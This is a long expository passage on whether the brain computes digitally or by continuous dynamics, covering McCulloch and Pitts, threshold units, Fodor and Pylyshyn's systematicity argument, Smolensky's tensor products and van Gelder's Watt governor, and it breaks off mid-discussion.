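# Discrete logic or continuous dynamics in the brain, and what the answer says about intuitive and logical machines

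## The question and the terms it uses

Since the 1940s, neuroscientists, mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed over whether the human brain works like a digital computer, an analog device, or neither. A digital computer processes strings of symbols from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, by rules that depend only on which symbols occur and where. An analog device represents one quantity by the size of another, as a thermometer represents temperature by the height of its mercury. People often draw conclusions about machines from this dispute, especially about whether computers can match human intuition.

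Freeman Dyson, a mathematician and physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, drew a conclusion of this kind in May 2014, when he was in Dublin to lecture on whether brains are analog or digital. In an interview for The Irish Times' *We are on the wrong track with artificial intelligence*, he assumed that artificial intelligence had failed and gave this reason: "You are trying to imitate an analogue device with a digital device." He was more careful in the lecture's abstract, which appears in the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies' *Statutory Public Lecture of the School of Theoretical Physics* (2014). He wrote that he could not answer the question but thought brains were probably analog.

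The failure did not last. The milestones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* include the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022. Both programs run on digital hardware, and later systems have gone far beyond them. This removes Dyson's evidence but does not show that he was wrong about the brain, which could be analog even if digital machines can do much of what it does.

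### The argument from continuity

Dyson's remark belongs to a line of thought that many people find natural. Spelled out, the argument from continuity goes like this:

1. The brain is continuous: its states can take any value within a range.
2. Computers are discrete: they have separate states with nothing in between, like the positions of a switch.
3. Intuition needs continuous processing that discrete machines cannot reproduce.
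4. So machines will surpass people in logic but not in intuition.

Dyson came close to asking this question, but never in this form. In *The Brain Is Full of Maps*, Dyson (2019) pointed out that people recognise a face, or a snake in the grass, in a fraction of a second and without conscious effort. He thought the brain probably does this by comparing images directly, without translating them into digits. In an earlier Edge essay, *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, he allowed that the brain might be partly digital and partly analog, and guessed that such a mind could lose some of "our finer feelings and qualities" if it were copied into a digital computer.

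The argument's three premises support only half of its conclusion, because they don't imply that machines will do better than people at logic. To reach that claim, the argument must also assume that logic consists of discrete steps and that computers carry out such steps faster and with fewer mistakes than people do. Most people who find the argument persuasive probably take both assumptions for granted.

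The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Whether the brain is continuous is mostly a question for neuroscientists, who record the voltages of single neurons and the joint activity of large groups. Some philosophers, however, have argued from the structure of thought that something in the head must be discrete. Computers seem to be discrete by design, but researchers who inspect artificial neural networks work with numbers that vary in very fine steps.

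The premise about intuition combines a claim about how intuition works in people, which psychologists can test, with a claim about whether a discrete machine could reproduce a continuous process. The second claim is a mathematical question, which Alan Turing's 1950 reply and John von Neumann's argument about precision address. Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by giving people and machines the same tasks and comparing the results. If machines do as well as people on intuitive tasks, the argument is wrong somewhere, but researchers can't tell from the scores alone which premise is false.

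### How a neuron works

The psychology textbook site Noba describes three main parts of a neuron. Branching fibres called dendrites take in signals from thousands of other neurons. The cell body contains the nucleus. A long output fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal to other cells. A synapse is the place where an axon comes close to another neuron's dendrite.

At rest, the inside of a neuron is electrically negative compared with the outside. A signal arriving at a synapse raises or lowers this voltage slightly. The shift, called a graded potential, can be of any size and fades with time and distance as it spreads. If enough upward shifts coincide, the voltage reaches a threshold, which BCcampus' *The Nervous System* puts at −55 millivolts. Channels in the membrane then open, positive ions flow in, and the voltage rises quickly to about +40 millivolts before falling back. This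 brief pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the axon.

The spike is about 100 millivolts, according to DePaul University's *Key Concepts*, and its size does not depend on the strength of the input. An input that barely reaches the threshold produces the same pulse as one that far exceeds it, while an input that falls just short produces none. A CUNY textbook compares this with binary code, which has a 0 and a 1 but no 0.5. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in a single neuron, because its inputs add up in graded amounts and its output is all-or-none.

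### McCulloch and Pitts

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts built a theory on the neuron's all-or-none output. They treated the firing of a neuron as a statement that is either true or false. They assumed that a fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make a neuron fire, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, that the only significant delay is at the synapse, and that the wiring never changes. Time in their model therefore advances in equal steps, each one synaptic delay long.

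From these assumptions they proved that for every network without loops, there is a logical formula that describes when each neuron fires. They also proved that for every formula of a certain kind (roughly, any that does not require a neuron to fire when all its inputs have been silent), there is a network that behaves as the formula describes.

McCulloch and Pitts's own example is an illusion of heat. A cold object that touches the skin only briefly produces a feeling of heat, while one that stays produces only cold. They reproduced this with a few neurons wired to compute "and", "or" and "and not". The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps.

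At the end of the paper they went further, stating that a network given a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the idealised symbol-processing device Turing described in 1936. They concluded that in psychology "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic."

McCulloch and Pitts's paper founded the digital view of the brain, but they denied that their formal equivalence was a factual explanation of how the brain works. They believed that a neuron's threshold for firing changes continuously with electrical and chemical conditions. They argued that one could ignore these changes because they make no difference to the logic. A neuron fires when enough synapses are active, and synapses come in whole numbers, so a threshold matters only to the nearest whole number.

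### Logic from threshold units

Later researchers gave each connection a numerical weight, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. A unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with its threshold. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes AND, because the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. Any threshold from 1 up to just below 2 gives the same result. With a threshold of 0.5 the unit computes OR, because a single active input is enough to exceed it.

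No single unit of this type can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when only x₁ is 1, so w₁ > θ, and when only x₂ is 1, so w₂ > θ. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, where exclusive-or is false. Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, explains this geometrically by noting that a single unit is a linear classifier. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the unit can only divide them with a straight line, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

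A second layer solves the problem. Both inputs go to the OR unit and the AND unit above, and these connect to an output unit with a threshold of 0.5. The connection from OR has a weight of +1, and the connection from AND has a weight of −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit | AND unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
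| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same circuit works under the original 1943 rules if an inhibitory synapse replaces the weight of −1. Its output then arrives two time steps after the inputs.

Somebody chose the weights in this example by hand. Training was the obstacle when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised the limits of single-layer networks in 1969. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Breaking Through* explains that people could design a network for exclusive-or but had no broadly effective way to train one. Backpropagation changed this in 1986. It sends the error at the output backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight a little.

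Networks trained in this way usually have smooth units instead of sharp thresholds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates the difference with a unit whose threshold is 0.65. With a sharp threshold, a total input of 0.7 gives an output of 1 and an input of 0.2 gives 0. With a smooth, S-shaped response, an input of 0.7 gives about 0.9, and a slightly different input gives a slightly different output. Connectionist networks are networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. The units of 1943 are the special case in which the only numbers are 0 and 1.

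### Three contrasts that people run together

People discussing the brain tend to use "continuous", "analog" and "not symbolic" interchangeably. Edge's *The Third Law*, an essay arguing that nature relies on analog computing for intelligence, draws three distinctions at once when it contrasts "continuous functions of values such as voltage and relative pulse frequency" with "logical operations on discrete strings of bits".

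Discrete and continuous describe a system's states. Digital and analog describe how it represents and processes information. A digital system follows rules about how symbols are arranged, while in an analog system the size of one quantity represents the size of another. Symbolic and dynamical are ways of explaining what a system does. A symbolic explanation uses discrete, reusable tokens that stand for things and combine by rule, while a dynamical explanation uses variables and equations for how those variables change over time.

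Scientists noticed the confusion early. In March 1950 the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued at a Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics, that the nervous system is more analog than digital. McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann attended, and Pitts told the meeting that digital and analog devices "are not opposite". In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini finds at least three senses of "analog" and "digital" in the discussion of Gerard's claim. Some speakers meant continuous and discrete variables. Others meant two kinds of machine, the differential analyzer, which solved equations by integrating continuous signals, and the digital computer. Still others meant two kinds of code, one using quantities that rise and fall with what they represent and the other using numerals. A spike is all-or-none, so it is digital in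 the first sense, but if a neuron fires faster when the stimulus is stronger, its firing rate is an analog code.

A clock whose second hand moves in steps is discrete, because the hand rests at only sixty positions. It is also analog by the definition in *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020), which calls a representation analog if the amount of some property specifies the quantity represented and rises (or falls) along with it, down to some limit of resolution. Here the property is the angle of the hand, which grows from 30 degrees to 36 when five seconds become six. If the hand has moved, time has passed, but because the resolution is one second, half a second can pass without the hand moving. A clock that displays numerals is also discrete, but it is digital, because the figure 6 is not larger than the figure 5 in any way that represents a longer time.

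More broadly, Maley argues against the common view that analog computing is continuous by definition. He points to parts of mid-twentieth-century analog computers, such as a rotating switch that made a voltage jump from one fixed level to the next. Other philosophers hold the common view. Philippos Papayannopoulos, for example, would count wheels whose teeth make them move in discrete steps as digital. The disagreement is partly about what the word "analog" means, but under either definition, having separate states and representing a quantity by a quantity are different properties, and evidence that the brain has one is not yet evidence about the other.

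The clock also has a dynamical description, and a very short one: add six degrees every second. No symbols come into it. A richer case, which Maley takes from a textbook on analog computers, is a mass of one kilogram that a spring holds to a wall. If x is the position of the mass, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration, then with the textbook's values for friction, spring and applied force

x″ + 3x′ + 16x = −80.

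The mass starts at x = 2, overshoots, swings back and forth a few times and settles. Once it has stopped, x′ and x″ are both zero, so 16x = −80 and x = −5. If someone nudges it, it returns to −5, and a state with this property is called an attractor. An electronic analog computer solves the equation with a circuit whose voltage obeys the same equation, so the voltage at each moment represents the position of the mass.

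A system can have continuous dynamics and still use symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a network whose units take continuous values can carry out the same computations as a Turing machine and can handle symbols that combine into larger structures.

### Levels of description

Whether something is discrete can depend on the level at which it is described. The transistors in a computer chip are switches, yet the voltage across a transistor varies continuously. Engineers make the signal discrete by convention and careful design. In the classic five-volt circuits that Rapley describes in *All Clocks Tick*, 0 to 0.8 volts counts as 0, about 2 to 5 volts counts as 1, and the range between has no meaning and serves as a buffer against noise. A circuit at 3.1 volts is in a different physical state from one at 4.7 volts, but in the same logical state. Whether the circuit is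 continuous or binary therefore depends on whether one is describing the voltages or the role they play in the computation.

The same holds for neurons. During a spike, the voltage follows a smooth curve through every value between the threshold and the peak. If the next neuron responds only to whether the spike came, the curve's exact shape is as irrelevant as the difference between 3.1 and 4.7 volts. The spike's arrival time is also continuous, but McCulloch and Pitts made time advance in equal steps in their model. Continuity seems to return at the level of a neuron's firing rate, which is a graded quantity based on discrete spikes.

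Computers also have such layers. In the 2019 discussion, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram asked Dyson whether a neural network with real-number weights was analog or digital. Dyson replied that it was digital, "a crude digital imitation of a natural process which was analog". He was describing the hardware, where each weight is a string of bits, while Wolfram had in mind the weights themselves, which training adjusts by tiny amounts. When another participant offered a borderline case, Dyson conceded that "most things are a mixture".

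The argument from continuity therefore works only if its two premises, that brains are continuous and that computers are discrete, both describe the level at which intuition happens. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, but this doesn't show that thinking is continuous, just as the continuously varying voltage across a transistor doesn't show that a laptop is an analog device.

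### Computation, logic and intuition

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a form of computation. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, stresses that the name covers more than one theory. In the classical version, the mind applies rules to symbols that combine into sentence-like structures, a hypothesis known as the language of thought. In the connectionist version, the mind is something like a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. Some versions allow analog or mixed computation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

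Because of this variety, discovering that the brain is continuous at some level would not refute the theory as a whole, and not necessarily even the classical version. That version describes the mind abstractly, and its supporters hold that the same computation could run on silicon chips, on neurons, or on pulleys and levers, which move continuously. Evidence that no discrete description at any level explains how people think would count against the classical version.

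Logic, as a skill, is reaching conclusions by explicit steps, each allowed by a rule. Someone who hears that Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower, and concludes that Fred likes broccoli, has taken one such step and can name the rule. Intuition is quick judgement whose steps the person cannot report, such as recognising an old friend across a station concourse. Machines may or may not be able to report how they reached an answer, so a fair comparison with people uses tasks that people solve by intuition.

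Neither definition mentions continuity, and neither should. If "intuition" meant "continuous judgement", half of the third premise would be true by definition and would reveal nothing about how anyone recognises a friend. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky both tied intuition to continuous processing, but as a theory that needs evidence. A judgement might be fast and impossible to explain because a smooth process in the brain settled into an attractor, or because the brain ran through many discrete steps that the person has no access to. Someone who works through a proof in logic, naming the rule at every line, uses the same neurons and graded potentials as someone who judges intuitively.

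## Philosophical arguments that thought is symbol manipulation

Some philosophers have argued that there must be symbols in the head, because nothing else explains the structure of thoughts. Their theory, the classical computational theory of mind, developed between 1960 and 1976 in the work of Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. All four compared the mind to a digital computer, but the brain would have to meet very different conditions for each of their theories to be true.

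The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in 1960 that mental states are like the states of a Turing machine. A table defines such states by listing, for each state and input, what the machine does and which state it enters next. For example, a turnstile has a table with two states. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. The same table applies whether the lock uses a steel bolt or a magnet. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and to cause wincing and a wish for it to stop.

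This view requires only that the brain's physical states fall into groups that follow one another as the table specifies. Within a group, the voltages can vary smoothly. Putnam later came to think this requirement was too weak to mean anything. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical system realises every finite table of this kind if we can group its states however we like. Other philosophers have since tried to say which groupings count.

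Putnam's states also have no parts. If believing that it is raining and believing that it is raining and windy are just two rows in a table, nothing explains why people who hold the second belief so readily form the first. In 1975 Fodor argued that thoughts do have parts, because people think in an inner language, mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. As Piccinini (2025) explains in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Fodor's mentalese resembles the formal languages of logic and computer science rather than English or any other spoken language, and people need it before they can learn to speak.

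A language of thought needs complex symbols that have simpler symbols as parts, and the content of the whole must depend on the content of the parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), applied this literally to the brain. If one brain state stands for P and another for Q, the state that stands for "P and Q" must consist of those two states in some physical relation. The same relation must join "A and B" to C in "(A and B) and C". This relation must also help cause what the person does next, so a brain would not qualify merely because it could be described in symbols.

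Newell and Simon, who built some of the first artificial intelligence programs, went further in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a machine that stores, copies and rearranges symbol structures has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. If those means are sufficient, a computer can be as intelligent as a person. Anyone who accepts this must reject the conclusion of the argument from continuity, unless intuition is not part of intelligence. If those means are necessary, people's brains must be symbol systems too. Piccinini attributes the strongest form of the classical theory to Newell and Simon, and to Fodor in 1975. In this form, the brain has digital processors that run programs stored in a separate memory. In a more moderate form, which he finds in some of Fodor's other work, the processors and memory are separate but there need not be stored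 programs. The weakest form requires only that the brain be some kind of digital machine.

### The argument from systematicity

By the late 1980s connectionist networks were winning over many psychologists and philosophers who were unhappy with the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained what they thought these networks lacked by comparing two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". One machine writes the symbol A whenever "A and B" appears on its tape. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled A. On the tape, the symbol A is literally part of the symbol "A and B". In the network, only the labels have parts, and removing the labels would not change how the network runs.

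Their main argument against such networks has six steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. (The original has "the girl" where this version has Mary.)
2. To think something is to be in a state that represents it. Connectionists accept this.
3. If the state for "John loves Mary" is built from symbols for John, loving and Mary, the same symbols can combine the other way round. Whoever has what it takes to think one thought then has what it takes to think the other.
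4. If the two states had no parts in common, it would be a coincidence that the two abilities always come together.
5. So the states do have common parts, and there is a language of thought.
6. Nodes in a connectionist network have no such parts. A network can explain the link between the two thoughts only if its wiring makes it work as a symbol system, and in that case the symbols do the explaining and the network merely implements them.

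Fodor and Pylyshyn called the property in the first step systematicity. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists: either their theory fails to explain systematicity and is therefore inadequate, or it implements a language of thought and is therefore not an alternative to one.

An older argument started from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability, and David Rumelhart and James McClelland did, pointing to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. The argument from systematicity does not assume an unlimited ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted learning a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is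 on Granny's mat, but native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought it likely that animals are systematic, because it would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

The first step is hard to deny in the example of John and Mary. How far it holds beyond that example is an empirical question, and some later researchers have argued that people are less systematic than classical theorists suppose. The third step has a subtler problem, which is that symbols with parts make systematicity possible but do not guarantee it. A programmer could write a symbol system with a rule that only men's names may come before "loves", and it would represent John's love for Mary but not Mary's for John. Classical theorists therefore have to add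 that the mind's grammar contains no such rules. If they may add this assumption, connectionists may presumably also assume that brains develop the kind of network that treats both thoughts alike.

The last step is the easiest to challenge because it covers every possible network that does not implement symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there did not seem to be any other explanations "on offer". This was reasonable in 1988, but it makes their argument an inference to the best explanation available at the time. Piccinini points out that even if one kind of network cannot explain an ability, another kind might.

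### Smolensky's tensor products

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many connectionists were already trying to build structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not be disagreeing about structure. Not every attempt answered the challenge. One proposal gave a network a feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these two features are as unrelated to each other as either is to "has a handle". A better solution would use the same pattern for John in both thoughts while keeping track of who loves whom.

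In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way for a network to represent symbolic structures. He treated a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. The string "aba", for example, has the letter a in the first role, b in the second and a again in the third. The network represents each filler and each role as a list of numbers, which are the activities of a group of units. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The products are the activities of another group of units, and the network represents the whole structure by adding the bindings together.

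For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). This example omits a third role that could hold the relation of loving itself. Each binding has 2 × 2 = 4 products, so it needs four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Mary as loved one | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × (−1) = −3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
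| Sum: John loves Mary | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved one | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Adding John and Mary without roles would give (4, 3) in both cases, so the network could not represent who loves whom. With roles, the two sums differ, and the network can also recover the fillers. To find the lover, it adds units 1 and 2 and halves the result, then does the same with units 3 and 4. For "John loves Mary" this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. To find the loved one, it subtracts the second unit in each pair from the first and halves the result. This gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is Mary.

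Recovery is exact here because neither role is a multiple of the other. With only two numbers per role, a third role would have to be a mixture of the first two, so each answer could contain traces of the wrong filler. Smolensky regarded this as a strength because an overloaded network loses accuracy gradually instead of failing suddenly.

The method does not require whole numbers. If John's pattern drifts from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), units 1 and 2 change to 4.1 and −1.9, and the network's output for the lover becomes (1.1, 2). The structure of lover and loved one stays intact while the states that represent it vary continuously. Smolensky thought that human language works this way, with discrete structures embedded in a continuous system, and that symbol manipulation can only approximate the system's processes.

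Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a tensor product has no real parts. When "John loves Mary" is written on a tape, the symbol for John is on the tape too and can affect what happens next. In the network, the units have the activities 4, −2, 3 and 1, which do not contain John's pattern of 1 and 2. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that because John's pattern is absent, it cannot cause anything.

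If the network reverses the signs of units 2 and 4, "John loves Mary" (4, −2, 3, 1) becomes "Mary loves John" (4, 2, 3, −1). The same operation swaps lover and loved one for any pair of fillers, without extracting either of them. A process can therefore respond to the structure of a representation even if the parts are not physically present as separate pieces. It is harder to say whether this counts as a mere implementation of symbols. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition, a classical system needs both representations with parts and processes that respond to that structure. Reversing the signs seems to meet the second condition, but whether the network meets the first depends on whether a part has to be physically present as a separate piece. Smolensky denied that the network had to be a mere implementation. He wanted networks to process these patterns by satisfying many soft constraints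 at once, because a network that only carried out symbolic rules would be as brittle as any other symbolic program. His account of intuition rests on the same idea. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists his model among several proposed answers to the challenge, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

Another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's judgements has held up less well. They accepted that networks might be good at statistical inference, but doubted that much of thinking consists of it. Large language models are networks that learn from the statistics of text, and Piccinini notes that their command of language vastly exceeds that of any classical system. This would be compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view if training had produced symbol-like mechanisms inside the models, which researchers can find out only by examining them.

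### The language of thought today

In *The best game in town* (2023), the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the language of thought with evidence from across cognitive science. They claimed only that some mental processes use such a language, and they identified it by six properties that tend to occur together:

- Discrete constituents: a representation has separate parts, and one can change while the others stay the same.
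- Role-filler independence: the symbol for John is the same whether John loves or is loved.
- Predicate-argument structure: one part says something about what another part picks out, as "is red" does in "the ball is red".
- Logical operators: there are symbols that work like "and", "or", "not" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: a person can use the representation in many kinds of reasoning, wherever it came from.
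- Abstract conceptual content: a representation can stand for dogs in general, and not just for the look or sound of one.

Some of their evidence comes from perception. People can keep track of an object while its properties change, which suggests that the mind has one symbol for the object and others for its properties. Other evidence comes from reasoning in animals. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups behind a screen and then shows that one cup is empty. Like people, some animals go straight to the other cup, as if they had reasoned "it is in this one or that one; it is not in this one; so it is in that one".

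Piccinini argues that little of this supports a language of thought. Tracking an object requires the brain to connect properties with objects, but it can do that without anything like a sentence. The animals need to do something equivalent to "or" and "not", but even simple networks can do that, such as the threshold units that compute exclusive-or. Smolensky's networks have role-filler independence, since John's pattern is (1, 2) in either role, but they use numbers that can vary continuously. More generally, Piccinini objects that a mind could have all six properties, as the three philosophers describe them, and still not represent anything in a language-like way. The three philosophers had already conceded that "many, perhaps all" of the properties are not necessary for a language of thought.

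This criticism is stronger against the individual experiments than against the argument as a whole. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum based their argument on the properties occurring together in perception, in reasoning, and in animals and infants as well as adults. A critic who explains each result by a different mechanism still has to explain why the properties occur together.

The journal printed about thirty commentaries with the article. Joshua Hartshorne, a psychologist at Boston College, and colleagues agreed that language-like representations are part of the best account of the mind, but held that nobody can understand them apart from the rest of the mind. Some other commentators thought the language of thought was a useful source of models that brains only approximate. Others thought that human thinking fits its predictions badly, or that the hypothesis might be impossible to refute.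 The three philosophers gave their reply a more modest title, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023).

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues defend a bolder version, in which people have several inner languages that resemble programming languages. People remember regular sequences, such as AABBAABB or the corners of a square, better than irregular ones, which suggests that they store a short description ("two of each, repeat") rather than the whole list. Monkeys either cannot do this or learn it more slowly. Piccinini accepts the results but lists five mechanisms that would produce them, ranging from ordinary graded neural activity that is compressed to programs in a digital code. The experiments do not distinguish between them.

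### Discrete categories and digital codes

The classical theory needs a digital code, and Piccinini argues that such a code requires much more than discrete categories in the mind. Each digit has to belong to one of a finite number of types that the system can reliably tell apart. Digits also have to form strings with a definite order, because the order matters, as it does in 12 and 21. People walk, jog or run instead of passing through every gait in between, but these three distinct gaits don't form strings whose order stands for anything. People also often experience a sharp change at some point on a smooth physical scale, but the brain can produce sharp categories from graded signals by exaggerating small differences near a boundary.

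Language-like structure and digital encoding are separate properties, so a brain could have one without the other. Cursive handwriting can express any English sentence, although its strokes vary continuously and run into one another. A digital photograph consists entirely of digits but has no subject or predicate. Piccinini uses this distinction to define two kinds of language of thought. In the classical kind, the brain encodes sentences of mentalese as strings of digits and processes them by digital operations. In the nonclassical kind, the brain still has sentences of mentalese but encodes and processes them in some other way. Smolensky's tensor products show how this might work in principle, though Piccinini doubts that connectionist models of that sort describe the brain realistically.

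Piccinini believes that people have a nonclassical language of thought, closely tied to the languages they speak. He argues that people could hardly produce and understand sentences without brain states that reflect the structure of those sentences, and he notes that many people report inner speech. He also argues that neuroscience has ruled out a classical language of thought. In his view, the important features of spikes, their rate and timing, are graded, and the brain lacks both the precise clocks needed to arrange spikes into strings and a memory separate from its processors. The strength of this argument depends on what recordings from neurons show.

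Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper objected that even if single neurons are graded and noisy, large groups of them might behave at a higher level like a machine that processes discrete symbols, as transistors with continuous voltages do. Piccinini replies that continuous states must be heavily regimented to yield digits. Engineers do this in computers with exact placement of components, clocks and control circuits, and he sees no sign of anything similar in the brain. Another reader doubted that neuroscientists would recognise such signs if they were there. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor whose design is fully known, and failed to discover how it was organised. Piccinini answers that an earlier team had worked out the same chip by tracing it transistor by transistor, and that no one should believe in a digital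 code in the brain without positive evidence for it.

He allows one possible exception. When people follow memorised instructions step by step, as they do when working through a proof in logic, some parts of the brain may approximate a digital computer at a coarse level.

If Piccinini is right, Fodor and Pylyshyn could be right that thoughts have parts that recombine but wrong about the machinery. Their argument starts from which thoughts people can have, and different machinery can produce the same range of thoughts. They themselves argued against the connectionists that the brain being a network implies very little about how people reason. A VAX, a popular computer of the time, is also a network of elements that switch at a threshold, yet it runs programs on symbols. By the same reasoning, the structure of thoughts implies very little about neurons, so someone can accept the systematicity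 argument and also believe that every signal in the brain is continuous.

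## Philosophical arguments for continuous dynamics or a third kind of computation

Supporters of the classical theory often asked what else thinking could be, if not computation. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder responded by suggesting that the mind may be less like a Turing machine than like the governor, an eighteenth-century device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed.

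### How Watt's governor works

A steam engine turns a flywheel, which drives machinery such as the spinning machines in a cotton mill. The flywheel's speed varies with the steam pressure and the load on the machinery. To keep the speed steady, someone or something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve that lets steam into the engine.

Watt geared a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hinged two arms to the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

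If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω is the speed of the flywheel, the arms obey the equation

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′.

The left side is the arms' acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward push of the rotation, which grows with the square of the spindle's speed nω (n is the gear ratio). The second is the pull of gravity, where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction in the hinges, which is proportional to the arms' velocity θ′.

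The engine needs an equation too. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use

Iω′ = k cos θ − G.

Here, I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, k cos θ is the turning force from the steam, which falls as the arms rise, and G is the opposing force from the load. The arms and the engine are coupled, meaning that the engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine.

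Once the system settles, cos θ = G/k and (nω)² = g/(l cos θ). Suppose the arms are 30 centimetres long, the spindle turns at the same speed as the flywheel, and the load takes up half the engine's maximum force. The arms then rest at 60 degrees and the engine makes about 77 turns a minute. If the load becomes 10 per cent heavier, the arms drop to about 57 degrees and the speed falls to about 74 turns a minute. If the valve were instead fixed in its old position, the engine in this model would slow until it stopped.

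The steady speed is an attractor only if the hinges have enough friction, which means r must be greater than 2G/(Iω), where ω is the steady speed. With less friction, the arms overshoot further on each swing and the engine's speed varies more and more.

### A governor that computes

For contrast, van Gelder imagined a governor that solves the same problem by calculation. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, gives its procedure, which in slightly shortened form is:

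1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, calculate how far to turn the valve, and turn it.
4. Go back to step 1.

A device like this needs separate parts for measuring, calculating and adjusting, and these parts pass symbols to one another. Watt's governor has no such stages, because the arms move the valve while the engine is moving the arms. The list fixes the order of the steps but not how long they take. *What else could it be?* (2010), an online summary of van Gelder's paper, notes that a calculation could take ten years if that were fast enough to keep the flywheel steady. The equation for Watt's governor, by contrast, gives the acceleration of the arms at every instant.

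Van Gelder also argued that the arms do not represent the engine's speed. Their angle both affects the speed and depends on it, and the two match only when the system has settled. After a sudden change in load, when the governor matters most, the arms lag behind.

The point about lag is weaker than it looks. Rearranging the equation for the arms gives

(nω)² = (θ″ + (g/l) sin θ + rθ′) / (sin θ cos θ),

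so as long as the arms are off the vertical, their angle, velocity and acceleration together determine the engine's speed at every moment, settled or not. The philosopher William Bechtel argued that the arms stand in for the speed, since the governor uses them to make the speed control the valve.

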